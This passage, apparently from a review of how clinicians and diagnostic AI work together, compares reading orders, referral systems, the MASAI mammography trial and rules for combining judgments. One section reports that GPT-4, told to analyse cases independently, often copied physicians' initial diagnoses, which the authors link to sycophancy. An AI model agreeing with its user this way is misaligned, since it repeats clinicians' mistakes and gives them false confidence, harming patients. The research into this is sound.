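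Noticing bad advice and refusing to follow it are also different skills. In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated inaccurate advice clearly lower than accurate advice, while the other physicians distinguished less between the two. But radiologists still gave a wrong diagnosis in about half of the cases with inaccurate advice. They also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Questionnaires about trust in AI are therefore a poor substitute for observing what clinicians do.

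The advanced residents in the breast-report study noticed the AI's errors and acted on them. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage residents, it fell only from 4 to 3. A clinician who knows roughly what the risk should be can check the AI's estimate against it, so much of the skill at judging the AI probably comes from skill at the task itself.

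Martin tested whether a clinician's judgment of their own accuracy also matters. A radiologist who is 90% accurate and 91% confident on average is better calibrated than one who is equally accurate but 80% confident. Better calibrated radiologists gained more from AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others of similar calibration. Accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated, so the two effects partly canceled out in the analysis of accuracy alone.

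The effects were small. AI raised accuracy by 0.52 points on average, from 90.09% to 90.61%. The regression predicts a gain of about 1.7 points for a radiologist whose accuracy is one standard deviation below average and whose calibration is one above, and a loss of about 0.7 points for one with the opposite profile. The evidence is fragile, because neither effect was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and a more detailed measure of calibration was not significant either. But it makes sense that people who know when they are likely to be wrong would know when to take advice. Martin had previously helped find the same pattern among online participants who judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

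Familiarity with AI is a less promising predictor of which clinicians benefit. It did not predict benefit in the study of 140 radiologists, and in the studies of AI knowledge and performance that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, such knowledge either had no effect or was harmful. In the 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians who said they knew more about AI were more accurate, but radiologists also reported knowing more about AI, so their training in reading X-rays may explain the difference.

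Yu and colleagues conclude that without reliable predictors of how radiologists will respond to the tool, a hospital should measure each radiologist's response on cases like its own. Luck also affects these measurements. If 20 clinicians each read 50 cases with AI and 50 without, some of those with the largest measured gains will just have been lucky. A hospital that gives the tool only to the clinicians with the largest gains should expect a smaller benefit than the test showed, and should estimate that benefit from new cases.

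## Who judges first, the clinician or the AI

A clinician can get different results from the same AI depending on whether they see its answer before, during or after their own assessment. A hospital can often change this order with a software setting or a working rule, which is easier than replacing the tool or the staff. The order can affect how often clinicians accept the AI's good corrections (d) and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong (s).

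### Three procedures

In an AI-first procedure, the clinician reads the AI's answer before examining the case and deciding. The main risk is anchoring, the pull toward the first answer one sees. A doctor who has just read that a patient probably has pneumonia will look for signs of pneumonia, and may stop looking after finding a few. Anchoring should raise d, because it moves clinicians toward the AI's answer when the AI is right, and lower s, because it does the same when the AI is wrong. Starting from the AI's findings can save time, but clinicians who check only those findings will not catch what the AI missed.

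In simultaneous mode, the clinician chooses whether to look first at the case or at the AI's output. A clinician who looks at the output first is as exposed to anchoring as in an AI-first procedure, while one who studies the case first is partly protected. The effects on s and d should therefore be in the same direction as in an AI-first procedure, but weaker on average. The clinician goes through the case only once, so this mode should add little time.

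In sequential mode, clinicians record an answer before seeing the AI's output and can then revise it. Answering first protects against anchoring on the AI, but clinicians can become committed to their first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and tend to regret doing so, even when the reversal improves the result. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians, adds that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten the professional identity of senior experts. Commitment should raise s and lower d. Sequential mode should also take longest, because clinicians must return to a finished case.

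Imaging papers usually call simultaneous mode "concurrent reading" and sequential mode "second reading". According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, developers have validated most commercial algorithms for one of these two uses. A hospital should check which mode the vendor tested, because results from one may not hold in another.

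### A randomized trial of two orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared AI-first with clinician-first diagnosis among 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case independently and then compare its analysis with the physician's, listing agreements and disagreements and criticizing both. Physicians had an hour to complete up to six written cases.

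In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and could use its answer from the start. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written.

Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing where it came from. Physicians averaged 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the clinician-first group, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The difference of 3 percentage points between the AI-first and clinician-first groups was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

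The trial had no group working without AI. The 75% is the average score of the clinician-first group's initial answers, so that group's 6.8-point gain compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's response. Some of the gain may come from taking a second look at the case. A group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much. The AI-first group's 9.9-point gain doesn't have this problem, because it compares two randomly assigned groups of physicians.

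Physicians may also put less effort into their first answers when they know that help is coming, as may have happened in the kidney trial, but this trial shows little sign of it. In its predecessor, which used the same cases and scoring, physicians who knew they would have no AI had a median score of 74%.

Everett and colleagues give three figures for the AI alone: an average of 87% in the results, a median of 89.5% in the discussion, and 90% in the abstract, which appears to be the median rounded up. The physicians' scores of 85% and 82% are averages, so they should be compared with the 87%. The AI alone was ahead by 2 and 5 points, rather than 5 and 8 as the abstract suggests. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is also uncertain because the AI's score comes from only 30 responses to the same six cases. That score may be slightly too low, because the graders counted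 the first three of the seven next steps the AI proposed, though nobody had told it to put the best ones first.

### Decisions that improved and decisions that got worse

The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on what the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. These decisions account for 4 of the 19 points, so the advantage is about a third of a point per case. The two groups scored almost the same on the other 15 points, which are for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them.

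This is the trial's best evidence that order matters, and it concerns the part of the answer that most affects a patient. But it was one of several secondary comparisons, and the statistical test treated all cases as independent even though each physician contributed about four, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Order was also not the only difference between the groups, because the table comparing the two analyses appeared automatically in the clinician-first group but was optional in the AI-first group.

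In the clinician-first group, the score for actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians saw the AI's response and fell in 12 (8%). The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13, or about eight points gained for each point lost. Whether that is acceptable depends on which points were lost, since failing to order an urgent test is worse than naming a diagnosis too loosely. The 8% is a share of all cases, so it does not equal 1 − s.

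Nobody can calculate the same figure for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded an answer of their own. A hospital that uses an AI-first procedure has the same problem. If a patient is harmed, it can't tell from the record whether the clinician would have made the same mistake without the AI.

The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the clinician-first group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant, but they chose that analysis after seeing the data.

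### What changed since the earlier trial

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared 25 physicians who had access to GPT-4 with 25 who did not. Those with access could use it however and whenever they liked. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains in their trial to a system designed for collaboration. The AI alone scored about the same in their trial as in the earlier one, and so did physicians without AI, which supports this explanation. But the physicians in their trial also had more practice with language models. 39% used them at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. Randomly assigning physicians to the plain chatbot or the tailored system would have separated the effect of the design from the effect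 of practice, but neither trial did this.

The order of judgment can't explain why physicians gained more than in the earlier trial, because they did so whichever order they used. Both groups were told to paste in the whole case, so the AI had all the facts. In the earlier trial, physicians decided what to type, and Goh and colleagues suggest that poor prompting held their participants back. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that physicians may have anchored on their own first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, and notes that the trial tested none of these three explanations.

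### When the AI follows the clinician

The AI can also anchor on the clinician's answer. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. To check, they matched 29 clinician-first cases with 29 AI-first cases, in which the AI had not seen any physician's answer.

When the AI had seen a physician's three initial diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The check was small, covered only two of the six written cases, and took place after the trial, but the difference in diagnoses, roughly 14 matching lists compared with one, is hard to attribute to chance.

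The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Sycophancy makes the AI's second opinion less useful, because the AI may repeat a physician's mistake instead of correcting it. It can also make physicians more confident in the mistake, since they believe an independent system agrees with them.

The four-cell table gives an idea of the cost. Take the earlier example of an 80% accurate clinician and an 88% accurate AI with independent errors, where s is 0.8 and d is 0.6. Together they are right in 88.6% of cases. Now suppose that seeing the clinician's answer makes the AI adopt it in a quarter of their disagreements, whether or not the clinician is right. The share of cases in which only the AI is right falls from 17.6% to 13.2%, and the share in which only the clinician is right falls from 9.6% to 7.2%. Joint accuracy drops to

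72.8 + 0.8 × 7.2 + 0.6 × 13.2 = 86.5%.

The clinician's judgment is no worse than before, but the team loses 2 points because the AI has fewer corrections to offer.

The remedy is to give the AI the case without the clinician's answer and to compare the two answers only after both are recorded. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both judgments independently for this reason, but presents the idea as untested. An instruction in the prompt is evidently not enough. Software that analyzes only the image doesn't have this problem, because it never receives the clinician's opinion.

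### Simultaneous and sequential reading of images

Fogliato and colleagues tested both modes with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it after recording provisional answers. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and displayed a red flag if the score was at least 60%.

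Findings scored just below and just above the 60% threshold for flagging should be about equally likely to be present, so if readers reported those just above it much more often, the flag was probably the reason. The flag had a much stronger influence when readers saw it from the start. In this simultaneous mode, they reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in sequential mode.

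Readers in sequential mode revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. These 70 were about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for readers in simultaneous mode and 90% for those in sequential mode, so both groups ignored much useful advice.

The anchoring mostly affected less serious findings. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, readers reported it in 76% of cases in simultaneous mode and 65% in sequential mode. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that readers may have worked harder on the critical ones. If this pattern also holds for human patients, the order matters less for the most dangerous conditions than the overall results imply.

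Readers spent about 190 seconds per image on average in both modes. Those in simultaneous mode said more often that they would ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. They wanted a second opinion on 22% of the critical findings that they had seen but the AI had not flagged, compared with 9% in sequential mode. Sequential readers had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's findings, which may have made the disagreement seem less important. The difference in second opinions is only suggestive, because the study had so few participants and some never asked for one.

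Sequential mode did slightly better in a larger study of human patients. In *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations* (2023), Lin, Zhou and colleagues asked 36 ultrasound specialists to classify 709 images and videos of fetal brains. Each specialist read a third of them without AI, a third in simultaneous mode and a third in sequential mode.

| Readers | Without AI | Simultaneous | Sequential |
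|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 80% | 82% |
| Experts | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| Intermediate | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Trainees | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| Median time, all readers | 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |

The difference between simultaneous and sequential modes was statistically significant but smaller than the 3 points that Lin and colleagues had set in advance as meaningful. They recommend simultaneous mode because it is faster. Based on median times, simultaneous mode takes about 13 extra seconds for each additional correct answer compared with reading without AI. Moving from simultaneous to sequential mode takes about 200 seconds for each further correct answer. A hospital could reasonably choose sequential mode anyway, because three minutes of a specialist's time is a small amount to spend on a serious malformation. But the trainees gained almost nothing from the extra time.

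The readers' first answers in sequential mode were as good as their answers in the part of the study without AI, so they evidently didn't make less effort because AI help was coming. This makes it more plausible that a recorded first answer reflects what clinicians can do alone, at least in a test where they know someone is scoring them.

Direct comparisons like these are rare. Of the 38 studies of chest imaging that Li and colleagues reviewed, 19 used simultaneous mode and 20 used sequential mode, so only one can have used both. The evidence on time is also limited. Singh and colleagues found that sequential mode added 78 seconds per lung scan in three studies and that simultaneous mode saved 11 seconds in two. Neither result was statistically significant, and the confidence interval for simultaneous mode ran from about eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower.

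### Anchoring and commitment vary

Clinicians who answer first can still accept correction. In the studies described earlier that used this order, the share of good corrections they accepted ranged from 10% in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* to 64% among physicians who saw an answer with sources.

The value of d was higher still in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 395 of those, and 379 of the switches were correct. From these counts, d was at least 0.84 and s was about 0.7. The clinicians were often wrong at first and the AI was usually right, so they had good reason to switch. The range of d across studies,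 from 10% to at least 84%, is far larger than any difference between orders in the studies above, so a hospital that chooses sequential mode can't assume that d will be low.

Seeing the AI's opinion first doesn't always lead clinicians to defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms after a first opinion from either an AI or a human colleague. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, because it had raised more false alarms than the human readers and the radiologists' greater readiness to overturn its mistakes did not make up for them.

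### How the AI's reliability affects the choice

If an AI-first procedure raises d and lowers s, it should work better with a reliable AI than with an unreliable one. Suppose that a clinician who is 80% accurate has s = 0.5 and d = 0.85 when the AI goes first, and s = 0.8 and d = 0.6 when answering first. These values are only illustrative, because no study described here has measured both rates in both orders. If the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent, the formula for team accuracy gives the following results with an 88% accurate AI:

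AI first: 70.4 + 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.85 × 17.6 = 90.2%

Clinician first: 70.4 + 0.8 × 9.6 + 0.6 × 17.6 = 88.6%

With a 70% accurate AI, both are right in 56% of cases, only the clinician in 24% and only the AI in 14%:

AI first: 56 + 0.5 × 24 + 0.85 × 14 = 79.9%

Clinician first: 56 + 0.8 × 24 + 0.6 × 14 = 83.6%

The AI-first procedure is better by 1.5 points with the stronger AI and worse by 3.7 points with the weaker one, where it leaves the clinician no more accurate than without AI. The two orders are equally good when

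A / (1 − A) = [difference in s / difference in d] × H / (1 − H),

where A and H are the accuracy of the AI and the clinician alone. Here the difference in s is 0.3 and the difference in d is 0.25, so the AI-first procedure is better if the AI is more than about 83% accurate.

That threshold rises with the clinician's accuracy, from 69% for a clinician who is 65% accurate to 92% for one who is 90% accurate. With the same 88%-accurate AI, the weaker clinician would do better seeing its answer first, and the stronger one answering first. This assumes that both respond to the order in the same way, which is doubtful given the differences between juniors and experts in the previous section.

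Fogliato and colleagues provide the most direct clinical evidence for this interaction. They compared the two modes separately for right and wrong AI output, using the findings that radiologists usually agree on.

| Mode | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 96% | 62% |
| Sequential | 94% | 66% |

As expected, simultaneous mode was 2 points better when the AI was right and 4 points worse when it was wrong. If readers responded the same way to an AI with a different error rate, simultaneous mode would do better overall whenever the AI was right on more than two-thirds of these findings. But the 4-point difference is no larger than its margin of error, and the researchers decided to analyze this group of findings after seeing other results. They also used only one AI, and readers who noticed that a tool was often wrong would probably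 become more careful with it.

The other two comparisons are less helpful. Everett and colleagues used an AI that was clearly stronger than the physicians, a condition in which an AI-first procedure should do well, and their result tended to favor it. Lin and colleagues' AI was also stronger than the average reader. In an earlier test, it identified about 82% of patterns correctly, compared with 73% for readers without AI. With the illustrative values above, that difference would favor showing the AI's answer early, yet sequential mode did slightly better. Sequential readers examined each image twice, and the second look may have helped them even without the AI. A proper test would vary both the order and the accuracy of the AI, and none of these studies did so.

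Until such tests exist, a hospital that has not measured its tool's accuracy on local cases has good reason to start in sequential mode. This mode gives some protection against undiscovered errors, and because first answers are recorded, the hospital can calculate s and d from ordinary work. If those records show that the AI is much more accurate than the staff and that the staff reject most of its good corrections, the hospital can try simultaneous mode on the findings where the tool is most reliable.

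## Dividing cases between clinicians and AI

In the arrangements described so far, a clinician and an AI judge the same case and the clinician makes the decision. A hospital can divide the work instead. An AI can sort cases by risk so that the riskiest get more human attention, or it can decide some cases itself and refer the rest. Clinicians and AI can also judge cases separately and have their answers combined using a fixed rule. Only three of the 106 pooled experiments fixed the division of labor in advance, so the evidence in this section comes from other studies.

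### Sorting mammograms by risk

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could pick out the women who need only one reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
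3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading.
4. The AI flagged roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The AI's settings were meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. A hospital that copies the procedure should check what share of its own patients' mammograms score 10, because that share determines how many women get a second reading.

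The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. The last three rows of the table come from the trial's latest results, published after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that appear between screening rounds.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
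|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the top of the confidence interval, 18% more, was just within that limit. This is good evidence that cutting the readings did little or no harm, but it doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

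The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 76 more, while the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). In total there were 420 cancers with AI and 355 without, and chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared more than two years later, or never. Finding them helps women whose cancers would have appeared later, but the other women are treated unnecessarily. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds will give a better idea of the benefit.

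MASAI tested sorting, visible scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Hernström and colleagues hoped the scores would make radiologists more alert to high-risk mammograms and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. The radiologists' own judgment also affected the results. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whom the AI had flagged as highest-risk. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the actual 1,110.

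Other programs have had similar gains in detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women that found detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls barely changed. Recalls vary more between programs. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, they fell by 20% in a Danish program and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review suggests that this depends on where a program sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements. It also notes that the threshold, which the operator sets, determines how much work is saved. A vendor's figure for time saved therefore means little unless the threshold is also reported.

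### Referring only some cases to clinicians

In a referral system, the AI decides the cases where it is likely to be right and sends the others to clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, present a system of this kind called CoDoC, developed mainly at Google. It works with any diagnostic AI that produces a confidence score, and its developers set the referral range as follows:

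1. They collect past cases with three pieces of information each: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test.
2. For each score, they estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right, separately for patients with and without the disease.
3. They choose how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity.
4. The system refers patients whose scores fall where clinicians have the advantage by that weighting. Clinicians then assess these patients in the usual way, without seeing the AI's output.

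If the AI was right in 60% of past cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and clinicians were right in 75% of them, the system would refer new patients with those scores to clinicians. At scores below 0.1, the AI might be right in 99% of cases and clinicians in 97%, so the AI would decide.

The range is hard to set because few screened patients have the disease. One American dataset had only 26 cancers for setting it. With so few, many different ranges fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighboring scores. The developers choose the amount of smoothing on a separate set of cases, then test the finished system once on cases they have not used. Smoothing did better than a simple search for the best threshold when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from, and made almost no difference with large datasets.

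The British test set had 25,856 women, of whom 414 developed breast cancer within 39 months.

| Procedure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, referring to the two-reader procedure | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, referring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

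Referring cases to two readers matched the sensitivity of double reading and improved specificity, with a third of the readings. The paper's abstract reports a 25% cut in false alarms, though the specificity figures imply about 21%. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe referral to one reader as more accurate than double reading. But referral to one reader has 3.2 points lower sensitivity, or about 13 more missed cancers out of 414, so a screening program might reasonably disagree.

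Referral doesn't help with every AI. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of them but gave no improvement for the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers fitted a very flexible one to the test cases. This isn't a fair way to measure a rule's performance, but it gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. For those two systems, the limit was barely above the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check on past cases before it pays for a referral system.

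*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reached a similar result with mammograms. Letting the AI decide the cases with the lowest and highest scores improved on the radiologists alone, but no version matched the AI alone, which was much better than the radiologists. Referral works best when clinicians and the AI have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early liver scarring, and a referral system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

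All the CoDoC results come from simulations that used opinions clinicians had already given. Radiologists who received only referred cases would see more cancers per hundred mammograms and might read them differently, so these results are less certain than MASAI's.

### When referral beats joint review, and when it fails

In the earlier example, the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 88%, with s = 0.8 and d = 0.6. If their errors are independent, reviewing every case jointly gives 88.6% accuracy. Referral can do better if the AI is confident in 700 of 1,000 cases and right in 97% of those, but right in only 67% of the other 300. The AI then decides the 700 confident cases and gets 679 right, while clinicians decide the other 300 without AI and get 240 right. Together they get 919 cases right, or 91.9%, and clinicians read 300 cases instead of 1,000.

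Referral does better here because clinicians who review the AI's confident answers reject more right ones than wrong ones. Joint review would get only 638 of those 700 cases right. Showing clinicians the AI's output for the 300 referred cases would raise their correct answers from 240 to 248. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) proposes a system that chooses whether to decide each case alone, refer it to a clinician without advice, or refer it with advice.

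Now suppose some of the 700 patients belong to a subgroup, such as people scanned on a new machine, for whom the AI is just as confident but right only 30% of the time. Clinicians are as accurate with these patients as with any others.

| Patients in the subgroup | Referral, all patients | Joint review, all patients | Referral, subgroup | Joint review, subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 88.6% | – | – |
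| 20 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 30% | 72% |
| 100 | 85.2% | 86.8% | 30% | 72% |

With 100 such patients, referral is worse overall. With 20, referral still has higher overall accuracy, so a hospital that checked only that measure would adopt it and misdiagnose 14 of the 20. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because these patients' scores look the same as everyone else's. The 72% for joint review may be too high, since clinicians tend to defer to a confident AI. But even if s fell to 0.4, joint review would get half of the subgroup right.

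Referral can work if the AI's weakness shows in its scores. In the British mammograms, the AI had much lower specificity than the radiologist for women over 70. CoDoC had no data on the women's ages but referred more of this group's cases to the radiologist, which recovered much of the lost specificity, though it still did no better than the radiologist. A new hospital can also reset the referral range using its own cases. Dvijotham and colleagues tried the same AI at an American screening center whose patients were not in its training data, and its accuracy fell. After they reset the range on local cases, CoDoC outperformed both the AI and the radiologists there.

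### Combining separate judgments

A fixed rule can use the AI's judgment without showing it to the clinician. The simplest kind uses the AI to catch cases that clinicians miss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

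In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined whole lists of possible diagnoses. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform, with 40,762 ranked lists from physicians, and asked five language models for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. The study is part of HACID, an EU-funded project on joint human and machine decisions, according to *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

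Software first matched different names for the same disease to one code. Each diagnosis then scored 1 divided by its rank, so first place earned 1 point and second place half a point. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one. The diagnosis with the most points came first on the combined list. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest, repeating this with different splits.

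Adding a single physician's list improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The combination was stronger because physicians and models made different mistakes. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis, whereas two models did so more often.

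Adding a second model can make the combined answer worse if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose a patient has sarcoidosis, and a physician and two models, all weighted equally, rank it second. If their first choices are tuberculosis, lymphoma and a fungal infection, each of these gets 1 point, and sarcoidosis wins with 1.5. If both models put lymphoma first, it gets 2 points and the combined answer is wrong.

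The benefit is probably smaller with current models, because the study used models from 2023 and early 2024, and physicians added least to the best of them. The platform's editors also selected the cases and may have left out many of the simple ones that are common in an ordinary clinic. No physician used the combined list to make a decision.

### When less interaction works better

In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) compared several arrangements in four medical user studies. The participants were 14 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessing endoscopy videos.

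In the least interactive arrangement, a clinician judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the two agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case without knowing either opinion, and the majority answer is used. The researchers simulated this arrangement using answers participants gave before seeing any AI advice.

| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
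|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Simultaneous mode | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Sequential mode | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Using a second clinician gave the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, though its lead on X-rays was only a point. It was one of the worst choices for ECGs, where even the AI alone did better. The formula for team accuracy explains both results. A second clinician who knows neither opinion is right equally often whichever side was right, so s and d both equal that clinician's accuracy. If all errors are independent and both clinicians have accuracy H, the result is

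T = H × A + H × [H × (1 − A) + (1 − H) × A].

For the MRI study, with H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, the formula gives 86.9%. For the ECG study, with H = 0.54 and A = 0.70, it gives 63.9%, because a second clinician who is right 54% of the time settles disagreements only slightly better than chance. The arrangement therefore suits departments whose clinicians are accurate alone but poor at judging the AI's advice. The formula overestimates accuracy if the same cases are hard for everyone, which may be why it predicts 89% for endoscopy when the simulation gave 85%.

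The comparison also favors the second clinician because that arrangement uses more human judgment. Radiologists and the AI disagreed on 32% of the MRI scans, so the arrangement needs 1.32 human readings per scan, compared with one in simultaneous mode. If another radiologist replaced the AI, the same formula would give 85.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from majority voting, and the AI mainly saves a human reading. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* found the same benefit with retinal photographs, where an AI and one human reader, with arbitration, needed far fewer human readings than two human readers.

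Cabitza and colleagues report that the second-clinician arrangement was significantly better than all others for MRI and endoscopy. But they based the margin of error on the number of simulation runs, which they could increase at will, rather than on the number of clinicians or cases. The result is therefore a reason to try the arrangement, but it doesn't prove that the arrangement works.

### The second look and the confidence score

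These arrangements remove different amounts of human checking. In MASAI, about 92% of women in the AI group had no second reading, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. In the CoDoC simulation, readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, which implies that nobody would look at about two-thirds of the mammograms.

A person reading a case may notice things outside the AI's task. Radiologists reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis can spot other diseases, which the software would not report. In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 recalls with AI support were due to symptoms the women had reported. A program that let an AI clear mammograms from the image alone would need another way to identify these women.

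The remaining human readings also depend on the AI's score. MASAI radiologists with AI support found more cancers of most types than those without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no sign that AI gives these cancers low scores. Such subgroups are still worth watching, because only one radiologist reads a mammogram with a low score.

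Language models are currently less promising for deciding which cases to refer. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites two studies finding that models' willingness to abstain was almost unrelated to their accuracy, and that they rarely abstained where it mattered clinically. Referring too many cases also does harm. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) notes that inappropriate referrals can delay care and add to clinicians' work. It doesn't count a referral as a correct answer, because there is no clinically validated standard for when a model should refer. Buyers should check that vendors don't either.

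A hospital that lets an AI clear cases alone should have clinicians read a random sample of them. The sample has to be large because even if clinicians find no missed cancers in 3,000 cleared mammograms, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per 1,000, which is a lot in a program that finds about 5 per 1,000. Each subgroup where the AI might miss more cancers needs a sample of similar size. Until such audits exist, the evidence for dropping the second reader is much stronger than for dropping both.

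## Roles, workload and organisation in the clinical team

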